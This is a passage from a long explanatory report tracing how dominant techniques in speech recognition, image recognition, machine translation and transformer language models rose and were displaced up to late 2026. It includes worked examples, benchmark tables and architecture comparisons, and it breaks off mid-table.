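Other researchers wanted a single network that turned sound directly into text, an approach called end-to-end recognition. Such a network needs some other way to match a long series of frames to a short series of letters. One solution, from 2006, is connectionist temporal classification. At each frame the network outputs either a letter or a blank, and the program then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. Writing a blank as "–", ten frames might give:

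s – – e e – e e – –

This becomes "see" because the blank between the two e's keeps them separate. In training, the program adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to "see", much as the hidden Markov model did for the three ways of dividing four frames. This method treats the output at each frame as independent of the others, an assumption that later designs dropped.

In *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023), Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues found that end-to-end systems had overtaken hybrids in research. On another Switchboard test, with about 300 hours of training speech, the best end-to-end system had an error rate of 5.4% and the best hybrid 6.6%. Earlier error rates on the same test were 23.6% for Gaussian mixtures and 16.1% for the 2011 network. Most of the improvement therefore came while hidden Markov models were still in use.

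Commercial products changed more slowly. In 2019 the Pixel 4 phone became Google's first product with an end-to-end recogniser that transcribes speech as it arrives. By 2021 Google's phone version was better than a much larger system in its data centres. Yet in 2023 Prabhavalkar and colleagues still saw companies lagging behind the research. Hybrids needed fewer passes through the training data and worked better when data was scarce. They also kept the language model separate, so a company could swap it when the subject changed, such as from weather to medicine. *End-to-End Training of a Neural HMM with Label and Transition Probabilities* (2023) describes hybrid results as still competitive.

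By 2026 the change was nearly complete among published systems. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng et al., 2025) compares 86 recognisers as of March 2026, 74 of them open. Its breakdown of the open models by design has no category for hidden Markov models. The most accurate models have an average error rate of about 5.4% on English, and most of them use the Conformer, a network that combines convolution (explained below) with attention. The makers of the closed systems do not disclose their designs, so a few hybrids may survive among them.

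### Hand-designed features and support vector machines

Recognising what a photograph shows is hard partly because the same object can appear anywhere in the picture, at any size and in any light. Before 2012 most systems dealt with this in stages. A program took thousands of small patches from the image and described each by a feature, a list of numbers that researchers had designed to change little with lighting or position. SIFT, a popular feature, divides a patch into 16 cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions within each cell, giving 128 numbers. The program then matched each patch to the nearest entry in a list of typical patches and counted the matches, reducing the photograph to a list of counts.

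The last stage was usually a support vector machine, a method that learns to separate two categories. Suppose a program measures how stripy an animal is. Two horses score 1 and 2, and two zebras score 6 and 8. Any boundary between 2 and 6 separates them, but a support vector machine picks 4, because that leaves the widest gap on both sides. Only the nearest examples, at 2 and 6, which are called support vectors, affect the result. Real systems did the same with thousands of measurements instead of one. To handle more than two categories, they trained one machine per category to separate it from all the rest and chose the category with the highest score.

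Only the end of this process involved much learning. If the features missed something important, the support vector machine could not recover it.

### ImageNet 2012

Stanford researchers and colleagues created ImageNet, a much larger test than earlier ones. It contains over 14 million photographs, which paid online workers sorted into categories. From 2010, an annual competition used about 1.2 million of these photographs in 1,000 categories. PASCAL VOC, an earlier competition that began in 2005 and served as its model, had only 20. The ImageNet competition's main measure was the top-5 error rate, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five guesses was right.

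Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, list every team's result up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later winners:

| Year | Entry | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, winner | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox, winner | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Tokyo, second place | Hand-designed features | 26.2% |
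| 2012 | University of Toronto, winner | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, winner | Convolutional network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google, winner | Convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, winner | Convolutional network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet, winner | Convolutional network | 2.25% |

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest by 9.8 percentage points with a neural network called AlexNet. With extra training images, its error rate fell to 15.3%. Methods based on hand-designed features had stopped improving. The best such entry in 2012 did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, although the comparison is approximate because the organisers had changed some categories.

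AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image and records how strongly each part matches. If a row of pixels has the brightness values 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, and a filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, the result is 0, 0, 7, 0, where the 7 marks the edge between dark and light. The network applies the same filter across the whole image, so each filter needs very few weights. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones and can respond to larger shapes. Researchers had designed SIFT to detect edges too, but a convolutional network learns both its filters and the processing that follows from examples. AlexNet had 60 million weights and trained on graphics processors.

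Companies had used deep convolutional networks commercially more than ten years before AlexNet won the 2012 competition, but only one of that year's six teams used one. The vast majority of 24 teams did in 2013, and almost all of 36 did in 2014. Hand-designed features lasted slightly longer in finding and outlining objects, where the 2013 winner still relied on them and used a convolutional network only to rescore its results. Most image researchers switched within a year even though they had to abandon nearly their whole system, whereas speech teams could add a network to their existing system and keep the rest.

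### Convolutional networks against vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applied a method from language processing to images. It cuts an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treats them like the words of a sentence. Attention lets every square draw on all the others from the first layer, while the early filters of a convolutional network cover only a few neighbouring pixels. After training on about 300 million images, vision transformers matched ResNets, the convolutional networks that had won the ImageNet competition in 2015, with two to four times less computation.

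Convolutional networks are designed to treat neighbouring pixels as important, while transformers must learn this from data. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) summarises earlier research in which convolutional networks did better with limited data and transformers commonly did better with plenty of data. This pattern led many researchers to expect transformers to overtake convolutional networks as data sets grew.

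However, ResNets were five years old by 2020, and later work improved on them. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network that equalled or beat transformers of similar size after training on a large data set. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and reached 90.88% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time. This figure is based only on a program's first guess, so it is not comparable with the top-5 results.

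Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, made the most direct comparison. They trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about four billion labelled images, with up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, then trained them further on ImageNet. They compared the results with published transformers, whose computing needs they estimated for the same chips:

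| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | TPU-v4 core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.4% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

With equal computation, the two types are almost equally accurate. The comparison somewhat favours NFNets, which Smith and two of his co-authors had helped design and had optimised for the TPU-v4. They estimated that their best network would need about 250,000 core-hours on the older TPU-v3, where ViT-g/14 had used 210,000 and SoViT 230,000. The results cover only one task. They are good evidence that transformers have no large advantage in accuracy, but they do not rule out a small advantage for either type.

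Smith and colleagues say convolutional networks dominated vision benchmarks for almost a decade before transformers increasingly replaced them. They suggest one practical reason is that developers can use similar components for images and text. Researchers switched even though the two kinds of network were equally accurate. Similarly, Arm took the phone processor market even though its instruction set gave little advantage in speed or power.

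### Which leads in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly finds that transformers are used more than convolutional networks. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that they have increasingly replaced convolutional networks for most vision tasks, sometimes in combination with convolution. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026), however, reports that modern convolutional networks have recovered much of the transformers' advantage.

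*DINOv3* (2025), which presents a family of vision models from Meta, shows how transformers and convolutional networks now coexist. The largest model is a transformer with seven billion weights. For users with less computing power, Meta trained smaller models to imitate it, some of them transformers and others convolutional networks called ConvNeXt.

*Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) reports on a sample of about 2,200 vision models from Hugging Face, of which 42.0% were transformers, 21.8% were convolutional networks and 5% were hybrids. The remaining 31% did not fall into these families. Transformers outnumbered convolutional networks by nearly two to one and made up 61% of the models in the three families.

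This sample comes from Hugging Face, which became popular through a software library for transformers, so its users probably favour them. The researchers also kept only models that their own software could process. A count of uploaded models doesn't measure how often people run each one, and many cameras, phones and factory machines use small convolutional networks that nobody uploads.

Transformers have displaced convolutional networks by the count of models on Hugging Face, since displacement requires only a lead, not a majority. They probably took the lead among new research models around 2022, though there is no regular count to confirm the year. The two are tied on accuracy at equal computation, so neither has displaced the other on that measure. There is no reliable count of systems in everyday use. Displacement therefore seems to have happened in research but remains unproven elsewhere.

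### Dating the spells

Of the other start dates, the one for hand-designed features is the least certain. 2005 is a convenient estimate because PASCAL VOC, the first standard yearly comparison, began that year. If hand-designed features combined with support vector machines already led in 2002, their period of dominance would be eleven years instead of eight. For speech, the period starts with the spread of hidden Markov models in the late 1980s, and its end depends on whether the technology is defined as the Gaussian mixture or the whole design around it.

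| Technology | Measure | Dominant from | Displaced | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures | Leading speech recognisers | late 1980s | about 2012 | about 24 years |
| Hidden Markov models of any kind | Leading speech recognisers | late 1980s | about 2020 (2018 to 2023) | about 32 years |
| Hand-designed features with support vector machines | Entries in image competitions | about 2005 | 2013 | about 8 years |
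| Convolutional networks (contested) | New image recognition models | 2013 | about 2022, or unfinished | about 9 years, or 13 so far |

Only one of the two overlapping speech rows should be counted as a case. The contested row, on convolutional networks in image recognition, matters more for the ten-year question. Convolutional networks were replaced within ten years if transformers displaced them in 2022, but not if they are still dominant. If the technology is defined as deep networks of any design, the move to transformers is a change within that technology, which has dominated image recognition since 2013.

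## Machine translation

The vision transformer is based on the transformer, which Google researchers created for machine translation in 2017. Phrase-based statistical systems had become the standard way to translate by computer in the mid-2000s. Recurrent neural networks overtook them in 2016 and 2017, and the transformer overtook recurrent networks about a year later.

WMT, a yearly contest that began in 2006 as a workshop on statistical translation, recorded these changes. Every team translates the same new texts, and human judges compare the results. Between contests, researchers have mostly relied on BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a machine's translation shares with a human one.

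### Phrase-based translation

The first statistical systems, which IBM developed around 1990, translated word by word. This fails for expressions such as the German "es gibt", which means "there is" but is literally "it gives". *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) compared several ways of translating short runs of words instead of single words.

Training starts from a large collection of sentences with their translations, such as the proceedings of the European Parliament. A program first estimates which words correspond to each other. It then collects every pair of word sequences whose words correspond only to one another, and counts how often each pair occurs. The result is a phrase table. Here is an invented extract:

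| German phrase | English phrase | Times paired | Times the English phrase occurs in any pair | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| es gibt | there is | 600 | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| es gibt | it gives | 40 | 100 | 0.4 |
| keine | no | 300 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| Zeit | time | 700 | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| keine Zeit | no time | 80 | 100 | 0.8 |

Each probability is for the German phrase given the English one, which is the reverse of the direction of translation. By Bayes' rule, the best English sentence is the one with the highest value of

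P(German | English) × P(English)

and a language model can estimate the second factor from English text alone, as in speech recognition. There are several ways to translate "es gibt keine Zeit":

- there is + no + time: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126
- there is + no time: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- it gives + no time: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

The phrase table alone scores "there is no time" only 1.5 times as high as "it gives no time". But if the language model makes the first sentence 200 times as probable, that sentence's combined score is 300 times as high. The full system also penalises phrases that move far from their original position and adjusts for the length of the translation.

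This approach beat a word-based system at every training size Koehn and his co-authors tried, from 10,000 to 320,000 sentence pairs. Phrases of up to three words did about as well as longer ones. A version that kept only grammatical units, such as complete noun phrases, discarded over 80% of the table and translated worse, partly because it dropped phrases like "es gibt" and "there is", which are not such units. As with speech, a simple model with plenty of data did better than one that used more linguistics.

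Short phrases can't link related words that are far apart. In "ich rufe dich morgen an" ("I'll call you tomorrow"), the verb is split between "rufe" and "an", and a table of short phrases has no entry that joins them.

### Recurrent networks and attention

A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time, calculating a new state, which is a list of numbers, from the previous state and the next word. In 2014 several groups used two such networks for translation. An encoder turned the source sentence into a final state, and a decoder produced the translation from that state word by word. Training adjusted both networks together to make the correct translation more probable. They replaced the phrase table, language model and reordering rules of earlier systems.

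In the early versions, the encoder had to fit a sentence of 50 words into the same number of numerical values as a sentence of five. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this limited translation quality. They kept the encoder's state for every source word and let the decoder draw on all of them, a mechanism now called attention. Before each output word, a small additional network scores every source word against the decoder's current state. The program converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted average of the encoder's states. Before producing "time", for example, the weights on "es", "gibt", "keine" and "Zeit" might be 0.03, 0.02, 0.15 and 0.80. The network learns to score the words as it learns to translate, without labels showing which words correspond.

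On English–French translation, attention raised a neural network's BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. A phrase-based system scored 33.3. The network could handle only the 30,000 most common words in each language. On sentences without rarer words, it scored 36.2 and the phrase-based system scored 35.6. Bahdanau and his co-authors called the two systems comparable, which is fair only for those sentences. The phrase-based system was also trained on a large amount of extra French text.

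Rare words were the main obstacle for neural systems. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, 2016) describes how a University of Edinburgh team split uncommon words into pieces, so that a fixed vocabulary could represent any word. The team also machine-translated ordinary news text from the target language back into the source language to create extra sentence pairs for training. These and other changes raised BLEU scores by 4.3 to 11.2 points.

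### The WMT contests of 2014 to 2018

Philipp Koehn writes in *Neural Machine Translation* (2017) that the shared task of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) received its first purely neural entry in 2015, and that almost all entries were neural by 2017.

| Year | Purely neural entries | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | None | |
| 2015 | The first, from Montréal | Competitive, but behind the statistical systems overall |
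| 2016 | About 14 of 102 | Edinburgh's in the top group in seven of the eight directions it entered |
| 2017 | Almost all | Nearly all the top places |
| 2018 | Almost all, most of them transformers | Nearly all the top places |

The 2016 figure is a count of purely neural systems, based on the system names and descriptions in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016). It excludes several entries that combined neural networks with phrase tables. The few purely neural systems ranked high. Three came first, second and fourth among 15 systems translating from English into German, and two came first and second among 20 translating from English into Czech.

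Older methods still won some directions that year. A rule-based program from the company PROMT clearly won from English into Russian, and statistical systems from commercial websites led in both directions between English and Turkish, which Edinburgh did not enter. The judges were researchers from the competing groups, who ranked anonymous translations and often disagreed. But the organisers collected about 569,000 comparisons and treated systems as tied unless the difference was clear, so Edinburgh's lead is unlikely to be chance.

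Google switched in the same year. Its neural system, a recurrent encoder–decoder with attention, began translating Chinese into English in September 2016 and covered eight languages to and from English by November. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) reported that it made 60% fewer errors on average than the phrase-based system it replaced. They based this figure on people's ratings of translations from 0 to 6, not on a count of errors, and measured how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the new one closed. From Chinese into English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the gap shrank from about 0.94 to 0.37. The improvement ranged from 58% for English into Chinese to 87% for English into Spanish. The test used isolated, fairly simple sentences, and a long document would have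 been harder to translate.

### How the transformer works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes a translation system without recurrence. The system, called the transformer, uses attention between the decoder and the encoder, as Bahdanau's did, and also within each sentence, so that every word's representation can draw on the other words.

1. The program splits the sentence into words or pieces of words and represents each by a list of 512 numbers. It adds numbers that mark the word's position, because attention by itself ignores order.
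2. From each word's list, the network calculates three shorter lists, the query, the key and the value. Training determines how it does so.
3. To update a word, the network compares that word's query with the key of every word in the sentence, including its own. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products and divides the total by the square root of the length of the key. The division keeps the scores from becoming too large for training to work well.
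4. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
5. The word's new representation is the average of all the values, using these weights.

Suppose the phrase is "the river bank" and the lists have four numbers each. If the query for "bank" is (1, 2, 0, 1) and the key for "river" is (1, 1, 3, 1), their products add up to 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 4. Suppose the totals for "bank" and "the" are 2 and 0. Dividing by the square root of 4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.67 for "river", 0.24 for "bank" and 0.09 for "the". The new representation of "bank" therefore comes mostly from "river", which helps the system choose the word for a riverside and not the one for a financial company. For all the words at once, the calculation is

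attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are tables with one row per word for the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key.

Each layer of the original transformer applies attention eight times in parallel with different learned weights, so that one set can capture grammar while another captures meaning. A small feed-forward network then processes each word separately. The encoder and decoder each have six such layers, and the decoder also applies attention to the encoder's output.

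The transformer's main practical advantage is faster training. A recurrent network cannot calculate its state at word 50 until it has finished word 49, so a 50-word sentence takes 50 steps in a row, however many processors are available. A transformer layer doesn't need the result for one word to calculate another, so a graphics processor can update all 50 at once. This also works for the decoder during training, because the correct translation is already available and the program blocks each position from drawing on later words. The trained system still has to produce its translation one word at a time.

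Attention also shortens the path between distant words. Information from the first word of a sentence passes through 49 updates to reach the fiftieth word in a recurrent network, but only one in a transformer. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length of the text, so 50 words need 2,500 comparisons per layer and 5,000 words need 25 million.

Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on English–German texts from the WMT 2014 contest. The table also includes the phrase-based system that won the contest, with its score taken from *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015).

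| System | Type | BLEU | Training computation (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2014 winner | Phrase-based | 20.7 | |
| Google, one network | Recurrent | 24.6 | 23 |
| Facebook, one network | Convolutional | 25.2 | 9.6 |
| Google, several networks combined | Recurrent | 26.3 | 180 |
| Facebook, several networks combined | Convolutional | 26.4 | 77 |
| Transformer, base size | Attention only | 27.3 | 3.3 |
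| Transformer, large | Attention only | 28.4 | 23 |

The base transformer beat Google's single recurrent network by 2.7 points with a seventh of the computation. It trained for 12 hours on eight graphics processors, while the large transformer took three and a half days. The computation figures are estimates from training times and the assumed speed of each type of processor, but the errors would have to be very large to reverse the computation comparison.

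Some of the transformer's advantage came from better training methods, not from its architecture. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018), a recurrent network that borrowed several of the transformer's techniques beat the original transformer on two standard tests. A transformer encoder combined with a recurrent decoder did better still. Google adopted this combination for its translation service, partly because recurrent decoders ran faster, according to *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020). But most researchers had already moved to the full transformer, which was quicker to train. Many image recognition researchers also adopted transformers, although improved convolutional networks could match them.

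Bahdanau and his co-authors added attention, which later became the transformer's central mechanism, to recurrent networks to make them better at long sentences. For three years it helped those networks beat phrase-based systems. Vaswani and colleagues then showed that a network with attention did not need recurrence. The best recurrent networks of 2015 therefore already contained the central mechanism of their replacement, although few people would have recognised it as a rival.

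### Language models in 2025 and 2026

The leading systems in recent WMT contests are large language models, most of them transformers trained on general text as well as translations. Only two entries used them in 2023. By 2025 most of the 36 entries did, usually after extra training on translation (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 language pairs. Professional translations reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs. Dedicated services such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below language models on every task (Dranch, *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, 2025).

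It matters that these are human judgements, because automatic scores can be misleading. In the same contest, an entry called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair by automatic scores, but people rated it considerably lower than the best systems.

In 2026 the contest's programme, as listed by Machine Translate's *WMT26*, included many entries in which several language models drafted, checked and revised translations. It also had one built from dictionaries and hand-written rules, for translating between Northern Sami and English. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its own translation models, gives scores on the 2026 texts from two automatic methods, both of which use language models as judges:

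| System | Type | Tencent's method | GEMBA, an older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General language model | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General language model | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version | Language model for translation | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | Commercial service | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| iFlytek Translator | Commercial service | 60.3 | 59.2 |

The ranking of the top systems is not reliable. DeepSeek's model scored highest by Tencent's method, at 92.6, but that method averages two judges' ratings, and one of the judges is the same DeepSeek model. The gap between the language models and the commercial services is much wider and appears under both methods.

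The results are less clear with a different kind of automatic score. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report that their company's language model scored 83.6 on the 2026 texts and Google Translate 68.2, with a language model as judge. On an older set of texts, scored by a program called xCOMET, Google Translate was level with the company's model, at 80.8 to 80.6. Language-model judges are probably more reliable here, since they agreed with human judges more closely than xCOMET did in Tencent's report. But they may still favour translations by similar models.

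Whether the dominant technology in machine translation has been replaced within ten years depends on how the technology is defined. Transformers have led since 2018, but networks trained only to translate led for about seven years, until general language models came to dominate the translation contest by 2025.

### How long the earlier methods led

Phrase-based systems probably became the most common kind of new research system around 2005, between the 2003 paper and the first WMT contest. They lost that position in the 2017 contest. In commercial use, Google moved its whole translation service to its own statistical system in late 2007. The first languages it switched to neural translation accounted for about a third of requests in November 2016, so the neural system probably passed half in 2017.

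Most 2017 entries to the WMT news translation task used recurrent networks. They were due about a month before the transformer paper appeared, and a year later most teams had switched to transformers.

| Technology | Measure | Dominant from | Displaced | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based translation | New research systems | about 2005 (2003 to 2006) | 2017 | about 12 years (11 to 14) |
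| Phrase-based translation | Google's service | late 2007 | 2017 | about 9 to 10 years |
| Recurrent encoder–decoders | New research systems | 2017 | 2018 | about 1 year |
| Recurrent encoder–decoders | Google's service | 2017 | about 2020 | about 3 years |

Recurrent translation lasted well under ten years on either measure, and Anderson and Tushman's four-year minimum would exclude it. Phrase-based translation lasted more than ten years among researchers and about ten at Google, where a few months determine whether it counts as replaced within ten years.

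## The transformer since 2017

Within about a year, the transformer spread from translation to language models, including OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, both from 2018. In June 2026, the Chinese business site Huxiu still described it as the foundation of GPT, Claude, Gemini and almost every other major model (*Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人*, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *Is 'Attention' the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) traces the current wave of AI to the attention mechanism that Bahdanau worked on in 2014.

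The companies that publish their models' designs have replaced much of the 2017 transformer design. Some of the largest open models now apply the original attention formula to the whole text in only a quarter of their layers, or in none.

### Changes inside the layer

Most language models keep only the decoder of the 2017 system, because they continue a text instead of translating one. Each decoder layer still applies attention and then a feed-forward network to the tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

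The original design marked word order by adding numbers based on position to each token's vector. Most later models use rotary encoding, which treats pairs of numbers in the queries and keys as arrows and turns them by an angle that grows with position. If each position adds 10 degrees, tokens 3 and 5 turn by 30 and 50 degrees, and tokens 103 and 105 turn by 1,030 and 1,050. The difference is 20 degrees both times, and position affects the attention score only through this difference. The network can therefore learn a relation such as "two tokens back" once and use it anywhere in the text.

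Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has no position encoding. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that, as far as he knows, it is the first model near the frontier without one. The model can still pick up word order because each token draws only on the tokens before it.

Most changes to attention save memory. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of every earlier token so that it does not have to recalculate them. Engineers have found several ways to shrink this store or the work of searching it:

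- Grouped-query attention lets several queries share one set of keys and values.
- Latent attention stores keys and values in compressed form.
- Sliding-window attention looks back only a fixed distance, often 512 or 1,024 tokens.
- Sparse attention uses a small extra network to pick the earlier tokens worth attending to, for instance 2,048 of them.

The feed-forward half of the layer has changed too. Raschka explains that a mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts. A small scoring step picks a few experts for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in most layers and uses 16 of them per token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are active at a time. This design lets a company add weights without a matching rise in computation per token.

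### An open model of 2023 and one of 2026

In *LLMs are complicated now*, Barber (2026) remembers Meta's language models of 2022 and 2023 as clean stacks of repeated modules. He uses Sebastian Raschka's website *LLM Architecture Gallery* to compare Meta's Llama 3 with Nvidia's much more intricate Nemotron 3 Ultra. The gallery covers about 100 models but includes none between GPT-2 and Llama 3 (2024), so the table below uses Llama 2 for 2023. The Kimi K3 column is based on the gallery.

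| | Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion, all active | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion active |
| Longest text | 4,096 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Layers | 80 | 93 |
| Layers with attention over the whole text | 80 | 24 |
| Position encoding | Rotary | None |
| Feed-forward part | One network per layer | 16 of 896 experts, except in one layer |
| Memory per stored token | 320 KiB | 27 KiB |

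The changes were meant to save memory, as the last row shows. Each of Llama 2's 80 layers stores 4 KiB per token, or 320 KiB in all. A million tokens would take about 330 GB, more than any single graphics processor of the time could hold. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* gives nearly the same figure for a model of this size. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights but needs about 28 GB for the same million tokens. Only 24 of its layers keep a store that grows with the text, which cuts the total by a factor of 3.3. Compression cuts the storage in each of those layers from 4 KiB to 1.1 KiB per token, a factor of 3.6.

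The 2017 transformer would be easy to recognise in Kimi K3, since both alternate between mixing information across tokens and processing each token alone. Kimi K3 also uses attention in a new place. Each layer in the 2017 design adds its result to a running total, while Kimi K3 uses attention scores to decide how much to draw from earlier layers. Raschka reports that this change adds about 4% to the cost of training and 2% to the cost of running the model, for a small but consistent gain in quality.

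### How hybrid models work

Kimi K3's other 69 layers use linear attention, a cheaper substitute. Full attention compares a new token's query with every earlier key. Linear attention drops the softmax step, and the sum can then be rearranged:

(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … = q·(k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + …)

The bracket on the right does not involve the query, so the model can keep one running table, add each new token to it and never process the old tokens again. The table stays the same size however long the text is.

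The drawback is that items in the table interfere with each other. Suppose three tokens have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and the values 5, 3 and 10. After two tokens the table is 5 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (5, 3), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. The third token adds (6, 8), which makes the table (11, 11), and the same query now returns 11 instead of 5.

Newer versions reduce the interference by checking what the table already returns for a key and adding only the difference. For the third key the table returns 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4, so the model adds 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (7.76, 6.68). The third key now returns 10, and the query (1, 0) returns 7.76, which is closer to the correct value of 5 but still wrong. Full attention stores the three tokens separately. If training has made the scores ten times larger, softmax puts 98% of the weight on the first token and the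 answer is 5.09.

Real tables hold many more numbers and can keep far more items apart, but a long enough text will fill any fixed table. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) cites this kind of loss as the reason to keep some full-attention layers, since purely linear models may be worse at retrieving exact details from much earlier in the text. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen models combine the difference-only update with learned gates that let old content fade.

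Nvidia's Nemotron models use Mamba-2, a state-space model. Like the earlier recurrent translation networks, it carries a fixed-size state from token to token, but its arithmetic lets a graphics processor handle many tokens at once during training.

The table counts only layers that mix information between tokens. Its figures for Qwen3.5 come from *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), and most of the others come from Raschka's gallery and notes.

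| Model | Full-attention layers | Cheaper layers | Share with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | 1 in 4 | Linear attention | about 25% |
| Qwen3.5 (0.8 billion weights) | 6 | 18 linear attention | 25% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 6 | 23 Mamba-2 | 21% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 8 | 40 Mamba-2 | 17% |
| Kimi K3 | 24 | 69 linear attention | 26% |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 7 | 35 linear attention | 17% |
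| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | 34 linear attention, 11 sparse | 0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0 | 69 linear attention, 24 sparse | 0% |

Some hybrids do not fit such a table. For example, each of the 36 blocks in the small model Falcon-H1 runs attention and Mamba-2 in parallel on the same input.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, went further by replacing the 24 full-attention layers with sparse ones. At the end of a million-token text, each query in those layers attends to at most 2,048 earlier tokens, about one in 500. The next query can still attend to any earlier token, which isn't possible once a table has blended the tokens together.

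Not every company has moved steadily in this direction. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) notes that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, went back from linear to full attention for its M2 model. But the MiniMax model that Raschka lists for October 2026 uses sparse attention in all 60 layers.

### Rivals at equal cost

Hybrids have done well against full transformers of the same size. Kimi Team (2025) reported in *Kimi Linear* that its hybrid was the first to beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The team was presenting its own design, so it had a strong incentive to look for favourable tests.

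Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) is more neutral, because the institute built both of the models it compared, a transformer and a hybrid with seven billion weights each. It reports that hybrids can match or beat transformers on standard tests. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, a study from Meta, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2025) also found hybrids' balance of quality and computational efficiency promising, especially on long texts, but said that developers had shared few systematic comparisons of ways to combine their parts.

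Models with no attention at all have a weaker record. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reviews three well-known designs, Mamba, Hyena and RWKV, all of which stayed under 15 billion weights. The Mamba and Hyena language models trained on texts of at most 2,000 tokens, and the evidence that they could handle longer ones came only from artificial tasks. This is a weakness in designs whose main selling point is handling long texts. They might still work at a larger size, but hardly anyone has funded the tests.

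Researchers continue to test alternatives to the transformer at small scale. In *Attention Is Not What You Need*, Chong (2025) built attention-free models of 13 to 18 million weights that came within 10 to 15% of equal-sized transformers on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Chong's method also scored slightly higher on a test of logical inference, 85.4% to 85.1%, but there it was only a final layer on top of DistilBERT, which is itself a transformer. Kimi K3 is more than 150,000 times the size of these models, so the results are little evidence of how the method would perform at that scale.

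A diffusion language model starts with a noisy version of a whole passage and removes the noise over several steps, whereas an ordinary language model adds one token at a time from left to right. This could make diffusion models faster and better at planning. *The Post-Transformer Era* compares the ordinary model to a typist and the diffusion model to a sculptor. Controlled comparisons between the two at equal compute are scarce, and no diffusion model is among the gallery's recent entries. A diffusion model can also use a transformer to remove the noise, so even if diffusion succeeds, it might not displace the transformer.

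### Does the transformer still dominate?

Raschka's gallery allows a rough count, with 35 models dated between mid-July and the end of October 2026. All 35 use some attention, but how many are transformers depends on how much of the original 2017 design a model must keep.

| Requirement for being a transformer | Models that meet it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
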